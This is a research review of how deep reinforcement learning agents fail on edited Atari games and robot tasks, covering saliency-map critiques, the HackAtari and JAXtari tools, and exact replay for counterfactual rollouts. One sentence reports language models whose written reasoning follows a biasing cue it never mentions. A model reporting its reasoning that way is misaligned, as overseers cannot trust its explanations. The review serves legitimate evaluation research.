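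The 14 percent must come from a training run that went badly, for reasons the paper does not give. Any agent judged against it could pass with a seventh of the normal reward. The other four specialists have the same weakness to a lesser degree, because each shows what one training run achieved, which is a lower bound on what is possible. An agent that matches the specialist may therefore still have played badly, though one that falls short certainly has.

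### Is an impossible position a fair test?

Like the corridor agent, the DQN was never trained on positions it could not have encountered. The player in Amidar never starts in the wrong corner, so a defender of the DQN can argue that failing there should not count against it.

Witty and colleagues reply with a thought experiment about an agent that has no network, only a table with an entry for every combination of state and action. With enough exploration, it could visit every reachable state and fill in the correct values. It would then perfectly satisfy the definitions of repetition and interpolation, but few people would say that it generalizes, because it only looks up stored values. Only a test in unreachable states would reveal this. They add that it is reasonable to expect extrapolation, because Kansky and colleagues had shown in 2017 that agents with a suitable representation of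 the game can do it under similar conditions.

The table shows that reachable states are too weak a test of generalization, but it doesn't show that every unreachable state is a fair test. *The Principle Of Unchanged Optimality In Reinforcement Learning Generalization* proposes that, for a fair test, a single policy should be optimal in both the training and test tasks. Witty's edits appear to meet this criterion. The rules stay the same, and the screen shows which segments are filled and where each character is, so one policy that reads the screen can be optimal in both the normal and edited games. A rule edit such as swapping two movement buttons would violate the principle.

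Even so, a good policy can exist without training giving the agent any reason to find it. *Explore-Go* (2024) treats generalization to unreachable states as a separate problem and observes that an agent in a single task only needs to act correctly along its best path. It proposes training on as many reachable states as possible, so that the network sees many different-looking states that require the same action and learns to ignore the differences. The success of the 50 random openings fits this idea well. The objection is therefore a fair defense of the DQN, but it doesn't justify taking the DQN's score as a sign that it understood mazes and enemies.

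Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, answer the objection differently, by making the games easier. If the cars in Freeway stand still, an agent that fails to cross the road is not failing because the game got harder. About 130 people each practised one of 15 Atari games, then played both the original and a changed version. They did better on the changed version in 13 games, and drastically better in 11 of those. The deep agents did worse in most. Even IMPALA, the agent that held up best, lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games, though its average across a wider set of variations stayed above the human level. Blüml and colleagues picked games in which most agents were already known to do worse on the changed version, so the results show that such failures happen, but not how common they are.

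The problem has also turned up in robotics. LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. According to *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), models that succeed more than 90 percent of the time on the standard tasks nearly collapse when the objects start in different places. In one group of tasks with moved objects, Pi0.5 succeeded 38 percent of the time, and OpenVLA and Pi0 never did. *RageVLA* (2026) attributes this to models having learned to replay trajectories.

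Results look much better on LIBERO-Plus, which tests seven kinds of change, including lighting, wording and camera position. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists 84.6 percent for Pi0.5 and 71.4 percent for OpenVLA-OFT. The newer *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2 percent on unedited tasks and 96.2 percent when the robot starts in a different pose, but it leaves changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of objects unsolved. Some of the brittleness can clearly be fixed. But the separate scores are more informative than the total, which can stay high even when the score for one kind of edit is near zero.

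### What people read into saliency maps

Witty and colleagues judged agents by their behaviour. Many other researchers have tried to explain agents with heatmaps called saliency maps. To make a perturbation map, they blur a small region of the frame, record how much the output changes, and repeat this across the frame. For an object map, they cover a whole object, such as an enemy, with the background colour. A Jacobian map uses a derivative to show how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Attention maps come from networks with a built-in component that weights parts of the input.

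Atrey and colleagues surveyed how researchers use these maps. Among 90 papers that cited the main methods, they found 11 that used the maps to make claims about an agent, with 46 claims in all. In every claim, the researchers interpreted the bright regions as what the agent focuses on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. They gave further evidence for only 3 of the 46.

That 7 percent figure has since become well known, but it depends on counting claims rather than papers. In the appendix, 17 of the 46 claims come from a single paper, and the 3 supported claims come from two papers. Counted by paper, 2 of 11 made some attempt at a test, which is still few.

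Some of the claims would be hard to test, for example that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but had "misunderstood" it as an enemy, or that an agent in a racing game "celebrates in advance" when it is close to its target. By contrast, Annasamy and Sycara suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent was memorizing positions, so they put an extra pellet beside its usual path. The agent left the pellet and continued with the moves it had learned.

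Atrey and colleagues propose a template to make such claims testable: a set of concepts X is salient, which implies that the agent has learned a representation R, resulting in behaviour B. For the tunnels in Breakout, the claim becomes that bricks are salient, which implies that the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, resulting in moving the paddle to hit the ball toward it. The template requires the researcher to name something in the game that can be edited and something the agent does that can be measured. The trained network is fixed, so if it recognizes tunnels, the saliency map should highlight a tunnel elsewhere in much the same way.

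### Three claims put to the test

Atrey and colleagues tested three claims of this form on agents trained with A2C for 40 million iterations. They used Toybox to edit the game state and then recomputed the saliency maps.

They first tested the Breakout claim by sliding the whole brick pattern sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right in that frame, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the saliency pattern was still not symmetric. They concluded that the map had responded to the tunnel's location at least as much as to the tunnel itself. This test measured the map and not the agent's shots, but it agrees with the Toybox experiments, in which agents did not seek out nearly finished tunnels.

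The next claim was that the agent in Amidar might use the displayed score to guide its route, because the score was often as salient as the player's figure. The researchers reset the displayed score to 0 every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it at similar intervals with a random number, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. They ran 50 games in each condition and followed the first 1,000 steps. Every edit reduced the reward, typically because the agent died earlier, but hardly changed the saliency of the score. The two edits that scrambled the order of the scores reduced the reward most.

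So the map correctly showed that the score mattered to this agent, but it was useless for predicting how the agent would respond when the score changed. For object maps, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27, so saliency accounted for at most about 8 percent of the variation. Atrey and colleagues write that all but one of these correlations were statistically insignificant, but in their table only the correlation for the frozen score is insignificant. The correlations are weak either way, and because successive frames of a game resemble each other, such significance tests make the evidence look stronger than it is.

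The last claim was that Amidar agents watch nearby enemies in order to avoid them. If so, an enemy should become more salient as it approaches, so distance and saliency should be negatively correlated. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, object maps gave correlations between −0.30 and 0.12 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved enemies closer or further away, all five correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04. The perturbation maps in the appendix show more clearly why the edits were necessary. In ordinary play, all five enemies had the expected negative correlation, from −0.19 to −0.32, which would have seemed to confirm the claim. After the edits, only one enemy still had a significant correlation, of −0.13. Something else that varies along the agent's route probably produced the original pattern.

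Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for finding hypotheses but bad for confirming them. They chose their agents arbitrarily and present the method as the contribution, so the three results are weak evidence of how often claims based on saliency maps are wrong. They also expect repeated edits to work poorly on agents with memory, which may carry the effects of one edit into the next.

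### Explanations since then

Saliency maps remain popular. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 32 works that use them, mostly on Atari games, but *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) finds no consensus on what they are for. Blüml and colleagues describe a misleading case. Maps of agents trained on Pong highlight the ball and both paddles, which a person would also watch. But the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and the agent estimates the ball's height from that paddle, so it plays worse when the experimenter hides the opponent or changes how it moves. The maps correctly show that the opponent matters, but not that the agent uses it to estimate the ball's height.

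Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, take up Atrey's criticism and make a better case for the maps. They add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, average it over a fixed set of frames, and track the result through training. In Breakout, DQN and the related algorithm QR-DQN placed about 60 percent of their saliency on the bricks by the end of training, compared with about 20 percent for A2C and PPO. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played as before. Recolouring the wall and the score display had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

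Here the saliency maps did correlate with a difference in behaviour, and there were ten agents per algorithm. But the comparison still rests on four algorithms from two families, which differ in much besides how much saliency falls on the bricks. It would be more convincing if, among the DQN agents alone, those with more saliency on the bricks also had a larger drop in performance with the new colour. Beylier and colleagues say that such profiles alone cannot establish that a policy uses a feature, so they pair each one with a behavioural test.

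Other methods build the intervention into the explanation. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) adds random disturbances to a policy's actions, records the effect on its total reward, and fits a simpler causal model that must respond to the disturbances in a similar way. Researchers now test verbal explanations in similar ways. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) separates plausible explanations from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its answer. It cites work by Turpin and colleagues, who added a biasing cue to questions for language models and found that the models' written reasoning shifted with the cue but never mentioned it.

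## Changing the original Atari games through their memory, and rewriting them again

Toybox and Intervenidar made Atari games editable by replacing the original programs, which left open whether the replacements were still the same games. Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt first kept the original programs. Their tool, HackAtari, runs a game in the ordinary emulator and changes it by writing new values into the console's memory. Two years later, much the same group also rewrote the games, in a collection called JAXtari.

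### Finding a paddle among 128 bytes

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) built on two earlier efforts to label the console's memory. In 2019, Anand and colleagues found that many of the bytes hold useful information about the objects on the screen, and published a tool that locates them. The Darmstadt group's OCAtari went further and identified which bytes in each game hold an object's position, colour, orientation and visibility. It uses these bytes to give an agent a list of objects as well as the picture.

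A researcher can look for such a byte by playing the game and noting which numbers rise and fall with the object, but this can mislead. In Pong, cells 21 and 50 of the memory both contain the height of the enemy's paddle, so their values move together. Overwriting cell 21 moves the paddle, but overwriting cell 50 does nothing, because the program ignores the new value and replaces it at the next step. Apparently the program works from cell 21 and only keeps a copy in cell 50.

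Some edits require changing many memory cells. In Freeway, where the player steers a chicken across a busy road, cells 77 to 86 hold the cars' colours and cells 33 to 43 control their movement. Setting the first group to zero turns every car black, and setting every cell in the second group to the same number makes the cars drive in line.

How long an edit lasts depends on whether the program later overwrites the byte. HackAtari can swap the maze in Ms. Pac-Man or move the player's starting point with an edit at the start of the episode. But the program recalculates a paddle's position as the game runs, which erases the edit, so HackAtari writes the value again at every step. It removes an enemy the same way, by constantly overwriting the cells that would bring it back.

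HackAtari has no access to a game's rules, so it changes a rule by letting the original run and using a script to undo its result each time. In principle, the same method could keep an Amidar enemy off its fixed loop, which a single edit fails to do. HackAtari can also change the reward without changing the game, for example to discourage shooting.

### The lazy enemy, step by step

In ordinary Pong, the enemy's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can steer by either one. The "lazy enemy" edit separates them by making the enemy stand still while the ball flies towards the agent, who plays on the right. With invented numbers, the 2024 version of the edit works as follows:

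1. The script compares the ball's horizontal position with its position one step earlier. It has gone from 60 to 64, so the ball is heading for the agent.
2. The enemy's paddle was at height 90 when it returned the ball, so the script writes 90 into cell 21.
3. The game runs on. The ball is now lower than the paddle, and the program's own rule moves the paddle down to 92.
4. The ball is still travelling right, so the script writes 90 again. On the screen the paddle stands still, apart perhaps from a slight tremor.
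5. The agent hits the ball back, and its position falls from 140 to 136. The script stops writing, and the enemy chases the ball by its old rule.

Blüml and colleagues later simplified the first step by reading the ball's horizontal speed from the memory cell that stores it. In both versions the enemy starts its chase late, so it is no better a player than before and probably a slightly worse one.

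A Pong score is the agent's points minus the enemy's, from −21 to 21, and an agent that presses buttons at random gets about −21. Against the lazy enemy, the DQN agents of Blüml and colleagues fell from 19 to −15, and their PPO agents from 18 to −15. Agents trained with a third algorithm, IMPALA, fell only from 9 to 6.

### The 2025 study

The first release of HackAtari had 50 variations of 16 games. By 2025 it had more than 224 variations of over 33 games, and Blüml and colleagues used some of them for the broadest test so far of how small changes affect trained Atari agents. They tested DQN, three algorithms derived from it (C51, i-DQN and MDQN), PPO and IMPALA. They downloaded most of the agents and trained the PPO agents themselves. All the agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original games, and they played 30 episodes in each condition without further training.

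The overall comparison covers 17 games. Blüml and colleagues give the number of variations as 30 in one place and 32 in another, and their list contains 32. To compare an agent's score M before and after an edit, they subtract the score R of a random player and compute

PC = ((M_mod − R_mod) − (M_orig − R_orig)) / |M_orig − R_orig|.

A value of −100 percent means the agent scores the same as a random player. In Pong, DQN's margin over the random player shrinks from about 39.6 to 5.6 points, a change of −86 percent.

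Every algorithm lost a significant amount over the whole set, but this measure can fall even when the score rises. When the formula is applied to the published scores, IMPALA loses more than half of its performance in ten of the 15 games. One of them is Bowling, where its score rose from 45 on the original to 62 on the variation. Random play rose from 63 to 90, so IMPALA fell further behind it. Because IMPALA played worse than random even on the original game, neither the higher score nor the lower measure is good evidence about shortcuts.

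Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive objects instead of raw pictures. These agents hardly reacted to changes of colour, as expected if colour never reaches the network. The most robust of them, SCoBots, choose actions with a decision tree over a list of objects. They had the smallest overall drop in performance, 20 percent, and stayed within 30 percent of their original performance on 9 of the 15 games. Most object-based agents still did much worse when the way the game works was changed. These percentages are relative to each agent's own original performance, so they don't show which agent plays the changed games best.

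In Pong, an agent that saw only the objects, with the rest of the picture masked out, scored 12 against the lazy enemy, while plain PPO scored −15. Both had scored 18 in the original game, and both could see the enemy's paddle. Training with PPO evidently doesn't always make an agent depend on that paddle, and it would be useful to know why these two agents differed.

IMPALA's resilience also lacks a clear explanation. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its method of collecting and weighting experience may explain it, but IMPALA also has a larger network than DQN. Comparing it with PPO can't show how much the network matters, because they write in the main text that PPO used the smaller network and in the appendix that it used one in the style of IMPALA.

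### The same games with human players

Blüml and colleagues recruited their human players online to check that the variations were no harder than the originals. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played one variation for 15 minutes. They earned £7 plus a score-based bonus of up to £3. According to the appendix, the researchers analysed data from 128 of the 160 people who finished, excluding those who stopped playing or had technical trouble. The results section refers to 134 participants.

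People's gains varied widely across the 13 games in which they improved. In Freeway, average scores doubled from 18 crossings to 36 when the cars were stationary. In Kangaroo, they rose from 460 to 2,431 points without the monkeys and falling coconuts. The smaller gains are less certain. With eight or nine people per game, the 95 percent intervals for the original and the variation overlap in nine of the 15 games. In Pong, scores rose from −15 to −12, which is a gain of 55 percent under the formula, but people still lost heavily.

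The argument only requires that people don't get worse, so the order of play is a bigger problem than the weak gains. Everyone played the variation last, after about half an hour with the game, and beginners improve quickly. If practice adds 20 percent to a score, a variation that is 10 percent harder will look easier. A second group that played the original twice would have shown how much of the gain came from practice. Practice can't plausibly account for the largest gains, but it could account for several of the small ones.

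### From a lower score to a shortcut

Blüml and colleagues argue that because the agents fail where people don't, the agents must have learned shortcuts, choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons, and that their policies are misaligned with the game's intended goal. They concede that a drop in performance on a harder version of a game would not show this, so they use easier versions.

Their reply addresses the difficulty of the changed games, but it doesn't rule out another explanation. A network's output on a picture unlike any in its training may be more or less arbitrary, even if it relied on all the right things in training. People find the changed games easy because they have a lifetime of experience with objects, colours and obstacles. The human scores therefore show that a player with that experience can cope, but not why the agent didn't.

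Space Invaders gives the clearest support for this rival explanation. Blüml and colleagues moved the shields to the right by one pixel or by three, a change that people often don't notice. DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 1,314 with the one-pixel shift and to 475 with the three-pixel shift. It is hard to name a misleading cue that a one-pixel shift would remove, so it seems more likely that the network was tuned too finely to exact positions. The one-pixel shift barely affected PPO and IMPALA.

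Unfamiliar images alone don't explain the failures either, because agents tolerate some of them. PPO scored 391 in ordinary Breakout and 413 when all the bricks were red, but only 4 with a red paddle and a red ball. The effect depends on which object changes, and PPO evidently needs the paddle or the ball to look as it did in training. Even here the comparison with people is awkward, because people saw the colours while the PPO agents saw the game in greyscale, where a new colour becomes a new brightness and may make an object stand out less.

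In other games the edit removed the agent's source of points. With the enemies in Seaquest gone, PPO and IMPALA scored 0, while people scored 12,192. People found other ways to earn points, but these agents had earned theirs by shooting. Whether such agents, which maximized the score they were trained on, count as misaligned depends on whether the goal was that score or what the game's designers had in mind.

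The first HackAtari paper includes a control that helps separate these cases. Delfosse and colleagues trained some PPO agents on the original game and others on the variation, for 10 million frames each, with three random seeds.

| Variation | Original game, original training | Variation, original training | Variation, trained on it | Random play on variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy enemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −20.1 |
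| Boxing, one usable arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | −10.8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, other maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 135 |
| Frostbite, stationary ice | 313 | 265 | 991 | 59 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Pong, Boxing and Ms. Pac-Man, the variation was about as easy to learn as the original, so the low score in the second column comes from what the agent had learned before. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, agents trained on the supposedly easier game also scored zero. Without enemies to punch or barrels to jump, the first reward lies at the end of a long climb, and PPO never found it. Delfosse and colleagues say that the agents had not observed any reward for reaching the end. A zero in these games is evidence about exploration, the search for reward, and doesn't show that an agent relied on a shortcut.

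That leaves the lazy enemy as the best evidence that the agent uses the shortcut, because there the researchers named the cue in advance and changed only that. The enemy's paddle keeps its usual colour and stays at heights the agent has seen before, so only its relation to the ball is new. But the score doesn't record how the agent missed. A sharper test would use the same memory cell to freeze the enemy at the top, middle or bottom, and record where the agent's paddle is when the ball arrives. If the agent estimates the ball's height from the enemy, it should tend to miss in the direction of the frozen paddle. If the unfamiliar combination of paddle and ball positions merely confuses the network, its misses should show no such tendency.

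### Ms. Pac-Man and Bank Heist

People failed to improve in two games, and these are the ones where the agents' failure is hardest to read.

In Bank Heist, the player drives a getaway car through a maze and robs banks. The variation sends police cars after the player at all times but rewards each robbery more. People's scores fell from 269 to 242, well within the margin of error, while every deep agent with scores for this game fell to exactly 0. The edit adds a danger, so it was not designed as a simplification, and it hurts an agent that depends on streets without police more than one that doesn't. The gap between people's small loss and the agents' total loss is still striking, but the added difficulty can explain some of it.

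In Ms. Pac-Man the variation is a new maze, and human scores fell from 997 to 674, or 37 percent by the formula above. Blüml and colleagues suggest fatigue as a cause, because the game is stressful and scores had already begun to slip during the first part of the session. They also suggest that people may have settled on a safe path through the first maze that didn't carry over to the second. If so, people showed a milder form of the failure that agents are criticized for.

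The absolute scores also look less bad than the percentages. PPO dropped from 7,225 to 357, a loss of 98 percent, but IMPALA and DQN scored 631 and 602 in the new maze, close to the beginners' 674, and MDQN scored 1,412, about twice the beginners' score. In the small human test of 2024, people's average rose from 4,592 in the old maze to 6,149 in the new one, but the spread was several thousand points and there may have been as few as three players. Neither human result is strong evidence of how hard the maze is. The control in the table is better evidence, because agents that trained in the new maze scored almost as well there as the others did in the old one.

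The study's game-by-game results strongly support the claim that a high score in an original Atari game doesn't predict how an agent will play a slightly different version. Showing that agents *systematically* rely on shortcuts would require identifying a specific cue in each game and testing whether agents depend on it. So far, the evidence for Pong comes closest to this.

### JAXtari

Memory edits can't change everything in a game. The ladders in Kangaroo are part of the game's program and never appear in its memory, so HackAtari can't move them. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) removed this limit in *JAXtari* by rewriting the games from scratch in JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code to run on graphics processors. They now have 45 games.

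A JAXtari game is a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, an observation, a reward and a signal for whether the episode has ended. The state has named fields, such as the ball's speed, and also contains the key the game uses to generate chance events. An outside program can change a field between steps. The agent can receive the picture, a list of objects or both.

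The experimenter passes modifications to the game when creating it. For example, `jaxtari.make("pong", mods=["lazy_enemy"])` returns a version of Pong in which the enemy waits after each of its shots until the player has hit the ball. JAXtari has two kinds of modification. An internal modification changes the code before the game is compiled, and can remove the monkeys from Kangaroo by replacing the function that controls them with one that does nothing. A post-step modification lets the original function run and then resets the monkeys after each step, much as HackAtari does. Internal modifications run faster and can change anything in the code, including the ladders, gravity and the size of a coconut.

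Compiled games also run fast. Delfosse and colleagues ran thousands of copies on one graphics processor and measured at least a million steps per second for each game, against at most 360,000 for the fastest version of the emulator on two server processors with 128 cores in all. These speeds come from different kinds of hardware and exclude the time an agent spends learning. An agent that learns from pictures needed 32 minutes on average for 100 million steps, and one that learns from object lists needed 8. Learning probably took most of that time, since a game running at a million steps per second would finish 100 million steps in under two minutes.

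### Is JAXtari the same game?

Like the makers of Toybox, Delfosse and colleagues gave up on an exact match with the emulator. They aim for what they call learning task parity, meaning that an algorithm should find the rewritten game about as hard as the original, for the same reasons. Their check has four stages:

1. A language model reads the official documentation and the old game manuals, and writes a specification of the actions, rules, rewards and endings.
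2. A second model compares the code with the specification, looking for rules that are missing from the code and for code that matches no rule.
3. Human experts review the matches. Where the code contains something undocumented, they play the original next to the new version to see whether it belongs there.
4. The researchers train PPO on both versions and compare the learning curves.

One example is Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping across floating ice. Pressing the fire button reverses the direction of the ice under the player's feet and removes one block from the igloo. The second model detected that the code removes no block once the igloo is complete, an exception the specification didn't mention. Human players then confirmed that the original game does the same.

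The audit compares the code with documents, so it will miss any quirk of the original that appears in neither. Only playing the game or training an agent on it might reveal such a quirk. The documents can also be wrong, as the Toybox developers found with Atari's own manual for Breakout.

Learning curves are a loose check on whether the rewritten games match the originals. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO for 10 million steps with three seeds on 15 games, and report that the curves for the two versions have similar shapes and end in the same order of magnitude, a standard that final scores of 2,000 and 6,000 would meet. They also report that agents find the same shortcuts in both versions of Kangaroo and Bank Heist, which similar learning curves don't guarantee.

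They did not run agents trained in the emulator in JAXtari, the more direct test that Toybox also lacked. They explain that trained policies are so brittle that minor details of implementation prevent such transfer. This is probably true, but it weakens the case that agents rely on shortcuts. If an agent fails in a faithful copy of its own game, where every meaningful relation is intact, its failure in an edited game can't by itself show that the edit removed a cue it relied on.

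Delfosse and colleagues then repeated the test on JAXtari's own modifications, using trained PPO agents on the same 15 games. Performance fell under most of the modifications, including simplifications and changes to objects' appearance, and rarely rose. This extends the HackAtari result to new kinds of edit, although the same group did both studies. But some of these modifications punish shooting, double the speed of enemies or make aliens chase the player constantly. An agent trained to shoot will score lower when shooting loses points, whatever it has understood about the game. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that not every modification makes a meaningful test, and advise researchers to report changes of appearance, rules, reward and difficulty separately.

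### Choosing between the two

| | HackAtari | JAXtari |
|---|---|---|
| What an experimenter can edit | Anything the game keeps in memory, plus colours and reward | Any object, rule, picture or reward in the code |
| Labour | Find the right bytes for each edit | Rewrite and audit the whole game, then write short edits |
| Games | Over 33 in 2025, with more than 224 variations | 45, of which at least 18 have no ready-made modifications |
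| Main risk of error | An edit hits the wrong byte or has side effects | The unedited game differs from the original |

Rewriting a game takes much more work than editing its memory, and Delfosse and colleagues thank the students of a practical course for helping with the rewriting. The collection still has fewer than the 57 games that researchers commonly use, and it lacks ready-made edits for some games that HackAtari covers, such as Amidar and River Raid.

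HackAtari uses the original game as the baseline, so a mistake in an edit can only affect the edited condition, and the experimenter can often see it on the screen. A mistake in a JAXtari game affects the baseline as well, but a JAXtari edit is a few lines of readable code, so another researcher can check exactly what it does.

Of the two, only HackAtari is suitable for agents already trained on the emulator, since those agents can't be expected to play JAXtari's games. JAXtari is better for questions about a training method, which require many agents. Training thirty picture-based agents at 32 minutes each would take about 16 hours on one graphics processor, and thirty is enough to see whether a habit such as steering by the enemy's paddle appears in all of them or only a few.

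## Running many futures from one saved state

A JAXtari game stores the random key for its chance events in its state, so a copy of that state determines everything that happens next except the agent's choices. In most simulators, the information needed to reproduce a run is split among the simulated world, the program around it and the agent. If an experimenter forgets to save part of it, the restored run starts correctly but then diverges from the original.

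In a counterfactual rollout, the experimenter continues from a saved state with one thing changed, such as a single action, and compares the result with the original run. If the run doesn't repeat exactly when nothing has changed, the experimenter can't attribute a difference to the change. A sensible first check is to restore the state, replay the original actions, and see whether the new recording matches the original.

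### What an exact repeat requires

MuJoCo's *Simulation*, the programming guide for a physics engine common in robotics research, defines an "integration state" that contains every input to the next step. Two copies of a simulation with the same integration state produce identical output.

| Part of the integration state | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Positions and velocities | Bodies start in the wrong place or at the wrong speed |
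| Actuator activations | A simulated muscle that was half tensed starts slack |
| History buffer | Delayed commands and sensor readings go missing |
| Time | A controller that follows a timetable starts at the wrong point |
| Plugin state | Extensions to the engine lose their own variables |
| User inputs, such as motor commands and applied forces | A push that the user had switched on stops, or an old one continues |
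| Warm-start accelerations | The solver begins from a different guess, and the last digits differ |

The last row, the solver's warm start, is the easiest to overlook. At every step, MuJoCo searches for the contact forces, starting from the accelerations of the previous step. Almost any starting guess leads to nearly the same answer, but small differences can grow exponentially, especially when objects collide. If an error of 10⁻¹⁵ metres grew tenfold every tenth of a second, it would reach a millimetre after 1.2 seconds. MuJoCo's documentation therefore recommends saving the warm start when results must match to the last bit. It guarantees exact repetition only within one version of the engine. Experimenters who compare many branches should also start the solver from the same guess in each, so that the solver doesn't add to the differences between them.

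The integration state does not include the model, which holds the masses, shapes and other fixed properties of the bodies, so the experimenter needs to save the model separately. If an experimenter saves only the state, doubles the mass of a block and then restores the state, the block returns to its old position but keeps its new mass.

A saved state can also omit the random-number generator. Shimmy, a package that connects ALE to Gymnasium, leaves it out of ordinary copies unless the user asks for it, and the package's documentation, *Atari Environments*, warns that restoring such a copy "will not give an identical environment". The Farama Foundation's *Source code for shimmy.atari_env* seeds one generator for the emulator and another for the wrapper, which uses it to vary how many frames each action lasts. By default, every action lasts four frames and the second generator has no effect,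 but an experimenter who chooses a random number of frames has to save both.

The wrapper may also count steps to end an episode after a fixed number. If the game is restored but the counter is not, the episode can end too early or too late.

To repeat a run from a saved moment, the experimenter must restore the agent's state as well as the simulator's. An Atari agent that receives the last four frames needs the three frames before the saved moment, and a network with internal memory needs the contents of that memory. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) uses a version of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, in which each tile appears empty with probability 0.9 at every step. A stationary box is visible in any one picture with a probability of 10 percent, but in at least one of 20 pictures with a probability of 88 percent. If the experimenter restores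 the puzzle but blanks the agent's memory, the agent loses the locations of most of the boxes. That may be a useful experiment on memory, but it does not repeat the original run.

An agent that chooses its actions partly at random also uses random number generators. PyTorch's *GlobalRNGState* describes a tool that saves the states of the generators in Python, the numerical library NumPy, and PyTorch, on the main processor and any accelerators in use.

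### Pearl's three steps

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, breaks a counterfactual question into three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction. They require a particular way of writing down the environment. Instead of giving a probability for each next state, one writes

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, uₜ),

where f is a fixed function and uₜ contains all the luck at time t. Buesing and colleagues show that one can always rewrite an environment with hidden states in this form. The steps are then:

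1. Abduction: infer the luck u from what happened.
2. Action: change one thing, such as aₜ, and leave the rest of the mechanism alone.
3. Prediction: run the model forward with the same luck.

If a simulator saves the state of its random-number generator, the experimenter doesn't have to infer the random numbers behind the original run, because the generator will produce them again. Rerunning with those numbers shows what a change would have done in that particular run, while repeated runs with fresh numbers estimate the change's average effect from that state.

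### Why shared luck saves so many runs

Reusing the random numbers also greatly reduces the computation needed to estimate an average difference. Suppose a delivery robot stands at a fork and the experimenter has saved the state there. The robot earns 20 points on either road, but loses 10 if there is a storm, which has a probability of one half. The second road also has sharp gravel, which half of the time causes a puncture that loses the robot 2 points. The robot's points on the first road, X, average 15, and its points on the second, Y, average 14, so the first road is better by 1 point on average.

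A cost c that occurs with probability one half has a variance of c²/4, which is 25 for the storm and 1 for the puncture. So Var X = 25 and Var Y = 26. The variance of the difference is

Var(X − Y) = Var X + Var Y − 2Cov(X, Y),

where the covariance Cov(X, Y) measures how far the two vary together. If each branch has its own storm, the covariance is 0 and the variance of the difference is 51. If both branches get the same storm, the covariance is 25 and the variance is 25 + 26 − 50 = 1. To estimate the one-point difference with a standard error of 0.1, the experimenter needs about 5,100 pairs of runs in the first case and 100 in the second. The average difference is the same either way.

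### When the same numbers decide different things

The saving depends on the same random number deciding the same event in both branches, which a program may not ensure. Suppose the robot's simulator takes its random numbers from a single list, and a number below 0.5 makes the event happen. On the first road, the program uses the first number for the storm. On the gravel road, it uses the first number for a puncture and the second for the storm. The storms in the two branches are then independent, and a storm on the first road coincides with a puncture on the gravel road. The covariance falls from 25 to 5, and the variance of the difference rises from 1 to 41. If the puncture instead happened when the number was above 0.5, the covariance would be −5 and the variance 61, worse than with separate random numbers.

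A programmer can avoid this by giving the storm and the puncture separate generators, or by calculating each random number from the event's name and the time step. But this doesn't help with events that exist in only one branch, or with events whose effect depends on what came before. With ALE's sticky actions, the same number may make the game repeat the previous action in frame 7 of both branches, but that action could be "left" in one and "fire" in the other. The longer two branches run, the less their random events match, so the benefit is usually greatest just after the fork.

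### Probabilities do not settle what would have happened

Careful programming cannot remove a deeper limit. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) illustrates it with an action that can lead to four outcomes and an alternative action that changes their probabilities.

| Outcome | Probability under the action taken | Probability under the alternative | Ratio |
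|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 |

The agent took the action and got outcome 2. What would have happened under the alternative?

A common way to pick an outcome is to lay the probabilities end to end from 0 to 1, draw a random number, and see whose interval it falls into. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, outcome 2 occupies the interval from 0.25 to 0.5, so the number that produced it was in that range. Under the alternative action, outcome 1 has no interval, outcome 2 occupies 0 to 0.25, and outcome 3 occupies 0.25 to 0.5, so the same number gives outcome 3. If the program instead lists the outcomes in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, the number is still between 0.25 and 0.5, but under the alternative action that range belongs to outcome 4.

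Both programs produce every outcome with exactly the right probability under both actions, so no experiment that only records outcomes could distinguish them. But they give different answers about what would have happened in this case. The first answer is odd, because the alternative action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before.

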